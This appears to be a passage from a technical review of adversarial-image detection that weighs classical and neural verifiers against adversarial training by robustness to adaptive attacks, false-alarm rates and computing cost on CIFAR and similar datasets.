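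The mismatch test's result raises a similar doubt. If its AUC is that of a yes-or-no check, the false alarm rate and the share of missed attacks add up to twice the gap between the AUC and 100%. For PGD with k = 1, the reported AUC of 96.49% gives a total of about 7%. Subtracting this and the network's 22.5% error rate from 100% leaves at least 70% accuracy at ε = 0.03. If that held against every attack, it would imply a CIFAR-100 classifier with 70% accuracy at ε = 0.015, or about 4/255. The best comparable classifier that Tramèr cites reached 79% at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes. The calculation is rough because it is unclear how Alkhowaiter and colleagues computed their AUC, but it is a good reason not to extend their result beyond the four attacks they ran.

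Detection can be useful despite Tramèr's theorem, because being robust at twice the distance is a real gain. Defences with mathematical guarantees show about the gain he predicts. One classifier was provably correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255, while a detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at 8/255. The theorem concerns worst-case attacks, so a detector may also be useful against attackers who don't know about it.

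### Secrecy, randomness, shorter lists and query limits

A defender might keep the verifier secret, as Alkhowaiter and colleagues assume. A secret forest is hard to protect, because an attacker can train a similar one on similar photographs. Carlini and Wagner tested this kind of secrecy by giving the attacker and the defender separate halves of the MNIST training data. The attacker built a copy of the defended model, attacked the copy, and tried the resulting images on the real one. The attack worked 98% of the time, the same rate as without the defence, and the average L2 change rose only from 5.1 to 5.3.

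Keeping the detector secret worked better for Feldsar and colleagues, whose simulated attacker stopped searching as soon as an image passed its copy of the detector. The mismatch test with a long list is easier to beat using a copied forest, because the copy only has to identify one wrong label that the real forest also lists.

The system's own replies reveal information too. Whenever it reports the wrong label, the attacker learns that the label is on the list, and a flag shows that it isn't. An attacker who has the network can prepare images for many different wrong labels and submit them one by one. The table estimates how often this would work if the attacker chose the labels at random, the forest's list included the true class, and the list stayed the same:

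| List length k | Wrong labels accepted | One guess passes | At least one of ten guesses passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 4% | 35% |
| 14 | 13 | 13% | 77% |
| 22 | 21 | 21% | 92% |

A limit on queries would therefore have to be very strict to protect a system with k = 22. An attacker with a copy of the forest would need even fewer guesses. Failed attempts would raise alarms, but an operator might not notice a few more among the frequent false alarms on clean images. Limits are more useful when an attacker has only one chance, as with a road sign.

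Shortening the list removes wrong labels directly, and the table shows a large benefit, but it also causes more false alarms.

Randomising the verifier makes its answer harder to predict. Of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested, the most resistant used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network on each run. It flagged images whose answers varied between runs. Their first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then drew several random versions of the network and searched for one change that fooled them all. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the average change was about five times as large as the one needed without the defence, but still invisible. They considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

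An operator could train many forests and pick one at random for each image. The attacker would then aim for a wrong label that most of the forests list. If 90% of them list it, nine out of ten attempts would pass the check. Forests trained on the same photographs probably confuse many of the same classes, so random selection would help only a little when the lists are long.

### A verifier trained against adaptive attacks

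Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier is a second neural network that starts as a copy of the classifier and learns from the attacks it will face. During training, a program repeatedly makes images that push the classifier towards a chosen wrong class, mislead the current verifier, and produce activations similar to those of real images of the chosen class. The verifier learns to give these images their original labels, while the classifier stays fixed.

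In use, the system calculates a suspicion score from the probability that the verifier g gives to the classifier's label:

$$A(x) = 1 - g_{f(x)}(x)$$

If the classifier's label is "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.03, the score is 0.97. Each class has its own threshold, set to flag 5% of the clean calibration images that the classifier assigns to that class. On test images, the false alarm rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%.

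Vashagh and Razavi-Far then attacked the classifier and the verifier together. Of the attacks in the table, the verifier had seen only PGD in training. APGD adjusts its own step size, and AA+Refine starts from images made by AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and improves them against the verifier. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. The table shows how many of the images that fooled the classifier also passed the verifier:

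| Data | PGD, L∞ | APGD, L∞ | AA+Refine, L∞ | Carlini-Wagner, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 57.5% | 57.1% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 56.8% | 56.0% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

More than half of the L∞ attacks passed the verifier, even though it had trained against a similar attack with the same budget of 8/255. Almost all the L2 attacks passed on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Their budget was 3.0, while an L∞ attack at 8/255 can change a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74 in the L2 norm, so the L2 attacks could make changes that were both larger and different in kind. The attacker also had to reach an assigned class, and an attacker free to choose any class might succeed more often.

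The simpler detectors did much worse. Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed a separate attack for each detector, using that detector's score. On CIFAR-10, 98% of the attacks passed a logistic regression that takes the network's activations as input, and every attack passed a simplified Mahalanobis detector. The logistic regression's AUC was 3%, so the attacked images usually got less suspicious scores than the clean ones.

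Adaptive training accounted for almost all of the verifier's advantage. In a comparison of versions of the system, removing it raised the share of PGD attacks that passed on CIFAR-10 from 53.8% to 99.8%. Making the training images resemble the target class internally did not help detection. Without this step, 51.1% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 passed instead of 57.2%, although the verifier became less accurate on clean images.

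These results are discouraging for a classical verifier trained only on clean photographs, because the logistic regression, a classical model, failed almost completely once the attacker targeted it. But the experiment did not directly test the forest used by Alkhowaiter and colleagues. Unlike the logistic regression, which took its input from the attacked network, the forest has no gradient and uses only pixels as input. The untrained second network was also a copy of the classifier, so it shared the classifier's weaknesses to an unusual degree.

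### Other evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers usually write the adaptive attack as a single objective that rewards fooling the classifier and penalises detection. *USAD* (2026), for example, gives the attacker full access to both models and subtracts the detector's statistic from the classifier's loss. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, use the same idea with equal weights:

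$$\max_{\lVert \xi \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L_{\text{cls}}(x+\xi) - L_{\text{det}}(x+\xi)$$

Here ξ is the change to the image, L_cls is the classifier's loss, and L_det is low when the detector classifies the image as clean. GraphRectify adapts a detector built for one network's activations to work on another's, so an operator can replace the classifier without training a new detector from scratch. Across three data sets and four adaptive attacks, the adapted detector's average AUC was 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained only on the new network. With a fixed threshold, it classified 70.8% of images correctly.

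This AUC is surprisingly high next to the 3% for logistic regression on activations in *Learning to Verify*. GraphRectify's detector is more complex, but it was trained on PGD images aimed only at the classifier, without the adaptive training that made such a difference in the other paper. The attack may partly explain the high AUC. The classifier's loss can keep growing after the classifier is wrong, so the search may waste much of its budget making the mistake more extreme instead of hiding it from the detector.

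The results for individual attacks support this. GraphRectify's AUC was 83.6% against single-step FGSM, lower than its average over all four attacks, although the other three take many steps and should be stronger. It would be useful to test an attack whose objective doesn't count further increases in the classifier's loss once the label is wrong. Carlini and Wagner had already found that the choice of loss function can determine whether a detector appears robust.

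Other evaluations focus on attacks the detector has not seen. *FeatureLens* (2025) summarises each image with 51 hand-made measurements of frequency, gradient, edges and texture, and feeds them to a support vector machine, boosted trees or a small neural network. Its tests cover familiar attacks, transfer to other attacks, and newer threats such as images designed to make AI models ignore their safety rules. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on PGD images, tests it on four other kinds of attack, and treats an attack aimed at the detector as a separate test.

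## Accuracy and running cost of a classical verifier

The less accurate a verifier is, the more clean images it flags. Suppose the primary network is right about a share a_f of clean images and the verifier about a smaller share a_g. With k = 1, they agree only when both are right or both make the same mistake, which limits the share of clean images flagged:

$$a_f - a_g \;\le\; \text{share flagged} \;\le\; (1 - a_f) + (1 - a_g)$$

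If the network is 94% accurate and the random forest 50%, they disagree on at least 44% of clean images, so the system flags at least that many. Checking the network's label against a longer list of the forest's top classes lowers this minimum.

### Accuracy on standard image collections

*Deep Forest* (2017) reports that an ordinary random forest was 50.17% accurate on CIFAR-10. Hand-made features do somewhat better than pixels. In *Feature Engineering is Not Dead* (2025), Sen, Maiti and colleagues trained a kernel support vector machine on 1,281 measurements of each photograph's edges, texture and irregularity, and it was 64.81% accurate.

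The table compares several classical models with a neural network on the same data. The last column is the lower limit from the formula.

| Data | Classical model and input | Accuracy | Neural network | Clean images flagged, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random forest, pixels | 50.2% | 93.6% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | Support vector machine, pixels | 57.8% | 93.6% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Support vector machine, hand-made features | 64.8% | 93.6% | 29% |
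| CIFAR-10 | Layered forests, pixels | 69.0% | 93.6% | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | k-nearest neighbours, pixels | 85.4% | 93–94% | about 8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest, pixels | 87.3% | 93–94% | about 6% |
| MNIST | Random forest, pixels | 96.8% | 99.1% | 2% |
| MNIST | Kernel support vector machine, pixels | 98.6% | 99.1% | 0.5% |

The MNIST figures, the two CIFAR-10 forests and the CIFAR-10 network come from *Deep Forest*. The others come from Sen and colleagues, who took most of them from earlier work. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 now reaches 99.50%. Using that figure would raise each CIFAR-10 limit by about 6 points.

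Accuracy varies between studies of the same kind of model. A linear support vector machine scored 42.3% on CIFAR-10 pixels in one study that Sen and colleagues cite, but only 16.32% in *Deep Forest*, which encoded the images unusually. The 57.8% in the table is more credible, because *Randomized Kernel Methods for Least-Squares Support Vector Machines* (2017) reports about 56% for a similar model. The best classical result that Sen and colleagues cite is 79.6%, from a program that learned small image filters by clustering image patches.

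On CIFAR-100, the forest used by Alkhowaiter and colleagues needs 22 guesses to match the accuracy of one guess by ResNet-34. They say a forest may be too limited for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million images, but they did not test one on it. Classical models can do better on ImageNet with elaborate hand-made features, which the leading competition entries used before neural networks overtook them in 2012.

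A classical model may do better than the network on some classes and worse on others. Abouelnaga, Ali and colleagues (2016), in *CIFAR-10*, found that k-nearest neighbours and a neural network differed in this way on some classes, and that combining them raised accuracy. In a check that flags an image when the two models disagree, the same difference would cause false alarms.

### Why pixel-based trees struggle with many classes

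Each test in a tree checks the pixel value at one fixed position. If the fox in an image moves a few pixels to the left, many of the tests now check the background. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it can recognise the fox's ear in either position. The forest has to learn each position separately, which takes many examples.

More classes usually mean fewer examples of each. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training photographs. If every test splits the photographs evenly, about 49 remain in each branch after ten tests, which is about five per class on CIFAR-10 and one for every two classes on CIFAR-100. The training program must then choose the remaining tests with very little evidence about most classes.

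Accuracy alone can exaggerate this problem. In *A Multi-Level Hierarchical Framework for the Classification of Weather Conditions* (2024), a forest given 3,072 pixel values was 33.14% accurate with 11 classes and 50.60% accurate with 3. Random guessing among equally common classes would be 9% and 33% accurate, so the forest improved on chance by more with 11 classes.

A forest can handle many classes if the images are aligned. *Deep Forest* tested one on portraits of 40 people, which are framed alike, so a given pixel usually shows the same part of the face. With five training images per person, the forest was 91.0% accurate and a small convolutional network was 86.5% accurate. With nine, both reached 95.0%.

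*When are Deep Networks really better than Decision Forests* (2021) compared the two kinds of model on subsets of CIFAR with 3, 8 and 90 classes and up to 10,000 training photographs. Forests were more accurate with few training photographs, and they always trained faster. The more complex networks gained the advantage as the number of classes grew.

### Computing time and memory

A forest of 300 trees with 20 tests on each path makes 300 × 20 = 6,000 comparisons per image. Adding up the trees' probabilities for 100 classes takes another 30,000 additions. ResNet-34 needs about 3.6 billion multiplications for a 224 × 224 photograph. For a CIFAR photograph, it needs about 75 million with the initial layers that shrink the image, or about 1.2 billion without them.

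These are rough estimates for CIFAR-100:

| Model | Memory | Work per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 85 MB | 75 million to 1.2 billion multiplications |
| Random forest, 300 trees | up to several GB | 6,000 comparisons and 30,000 additions |
| k-nearest neighbours, pixels | 154 MB | 154 million multiplications |
| Kernel support vector machine, 30,000 support vectors | 92 MB | 92 million multiplications |

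The forest does by far the least arithmetic, but it saves proportionally less time. Its comparisons read from scattered places in memory, whereas a graphics processor can do thousands of a network's multiplications at once.

The forest's memory use grows with the number of classes. The scikit-learn library, which Alkhowaiter and colleagues used, stores an 8-byte number for every class at every node of a tree. If each tree has 20,000 nodes, 100 classes take 16 MB per tree, or 4.8 GB for 300 trees. With 1,000 classes, a forest of the same size would take 48 GB. A program that stored only the classes present in each leaf would need much less memory.

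k-nearest neighbours has to keep the training images. For CIFAR, this means 50,000 × 3,072 values, or 154 MB at one byte each, and without an index the program reads all of them for every new photograph. At 50 GB per second, that takes about 3 milliseconds. ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, at 224 × 224 pixels, would fill about 190 GB and take nearly 4 seconds to read.

Compressing the images greatly reduces the computing resources that k-nearest neighbours needs. Reducing each CIFAR photograph to 100 numbers of 4 bytes would cut the memory to 20 MB. Compression need not reduce accuracy. On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, Sen and colleagues cite an accuracy of 91.56% for k-nearest neighbours on raw pixels and 93.98% on compressed images.

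A kernel support vector machine compares the input image with each of its support vectors, the training images that have a non-zero weight, so its running time grows with their number. Hard tasks usually produce many of them. The number of classes also matters, since a common method trains one machine for each pair of classes, which takes 45 machines for 10 classes and 4,950 for 100. Running time is less of a problem when the inputs are short. *Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest* (2021) found that a kernel machine and a random forest took about the same time when their input was a network's outputs.

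Hand-made features can take longer to compute than those of a small neural network. On a 112-core processor without a graphics card, Sen and colleagues took 898 seconds to compute hand-made features for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, or 15 milliseconds each. MobileNetV2, a compact network, produced its features in about 93 seconds, or 1.6 milliseconds each. MobileNetV2 was also more accurate, at 92.43% compared with 64.81% for the support vector machine.

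The 93 seconds may understate the network's prediction time. Training took about 26 milliseconds per photograph per round, and a training step usually takes about three times as long as a prediction, which suggests about 9 milliseconds per prediction. Even then, the network would be faster and much more accurate. Better-written software could also compute the hand-made features faster.

### Training the verifier

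Classical models are usually faster to train than neural networks. Sen and colleagues trained their support vector machine in 4,950 seconds, while adapting MobileNetV2 to CIFAR-10 took 23,054 seconds, not counting its earlier training on ImageNet. But a neural network can train faster than a classical model when it runs on a graphics card. In a text-classification test in *Deep Forest*, the layered forests took 40 minutes to train. The neural network took 77.5 minutes on the same processors and 11.6 minutes on a graphics card.

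An operator pays to train the verifier once, and again whenever the classes change, but handling flagged images costs money for as long as the system is in use.

### Dealing with flagged images

When attacks are rare, the CIFAR-100 system at k = 22 leaves an estimated 28% to 36% of images unanswered. For every 10,000 images, a person would have to look at 2,800 to 3,600, which would take 8 to 10 hours at ten seconds each. Even if the forest took 10 milliseconds per image, it would process all 10,000 images in under two minutes.

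The operator could send flagged images to a larger network instead. If that network costs ten times as much to run as the primary one and receives 32% of the images, the average cost per image rises to 1 + 0.32 × 10 = 4.2 times the original. An attack might also fool the larger network.

Flagged images create the least extra work where people already check every result, as physicians usually do. The verifier is also less useful there, because those people may notice the classifier's mistakes without it.

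### Using a second neural network instead

The neural verifier built by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, which needs more computing than a classical one, took 0.36 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image and 1.4 milliseconds per STL-10 image, which is larger. It runs two networks of the same design, so checking the label roughly doubles the computing needed for each image.

The verifier classified 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.0% for the classifier. A forest on pixels did far worse, at 50.2%. At the system's false alarm rate of 5.55%, a person would have to check about 555 of 10,000 clean images, which would take about an hour and a half at ten seconds each. The saving over the forest is approximate because CIFAR-10 is an easier task than CIFAR-100. But the extra computing takes only a few seconds and could save hours of human work.

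The neural verifier takes a lot of computation to train. For each training image, the program takes seven attack steps, each with a forward and backward pass through both networks, and then trains the verifier on the clean and attacked versions. That makes about 16 forward and backward passes per image, compared with one in ordinary training. Allowing for the number of images and rounds, training the verifier probably took four to five times as much computation as training the classifier. A forest needs no attacked images for training. Even after training on attacked images, the neural verifier let through more than half of the adaptive L∞ attacks.

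### Using adversarial training instead

An adversarially trained network needs no verifier and answers every image. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such networks with AutoAttack. Bunzel compared its entries with ordinary networks in July 2026, when the newest model on the leaderboard still dated from 2024. These are the most robust entries:

| Data | L∞ budget | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary network, clean |
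|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The gap in clean accuracy partly reflects different network designs. When Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact design.

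The most robust CIFAR-100 network is almost as accurate on clean images as the undefended ResNet-34 that Alkhowaiter and colleagues started with, which scored 77.47%, but it has more than ten times as many weights. PreActResNet-18, which is smaller than ResNet-34, is a fairer comparison for an operator with limited computing power. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that PreActResNet-18, trained with one established form of adversarial training, scored 54.10% on clean CIFAR-100 images and 25.16% under attack.

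By the earlier estimates, ResNet-34 with the mismatch test at k = 22 would accept and correctly classify about 60% of clean images, which is better than the small robust network and worse than the large one. The accuracies under attack are harder to compare, because AutoAttack targets the robust networks directly, while nobody seems to have evaluated the mismatch test against an attacker who knows about the forest.

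Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training because the program must attack every image in every round. With the seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used, it takes about eight times as long. Testing is also slow. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images because making one adversarial example takes dozens of passes through the network.

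An operator with two models could also combine their outputs to improve the answer, whereas the mismatch test can only be used to withhold it. Among the CIFAR-10 entries that Bunzel examined for L∞ attacks, the one with the highest clean accuracy, about 95.2%, mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one.

### Where a classical verifier could pay

A forest is most useful as a verifier when its accuracy is close to the network's. This can happen when there are few classes, when the images are framed alike, or when each input is a short list of measurements. *Deep Forest* reports 96.50% accuracy for a forest and 95.70% for a small neural network on a data set that describes each letter of the alphabet by 16 measurements. At those accuracies, the system would flag between 0.8% and 7.8% of clean inputs, depending on how often both models failed on the same inputs.

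However, simple or structured data, such as handwritten digits and loan applications, are also where attacks on networks most often fooled forests. An engineer should therefore measure how often attacks on the network also fool the forest on the actual task before relying on the low false alarm rate.

A classical verifier is more promising on small devices that have room for the primary network but not for a second one. A forest of 50 trees with at most ten tests per path has about 100,000 nodes. If each node takes 8 bytes and each leaf stores only one class, the forest would fit in less than 1 MB and need at most 500 comparisons per image. A forest this small would probably be too inaccurate for CIFAR-100, but it might be enough for a camera that sorts parts on a conveyor belt into three types.
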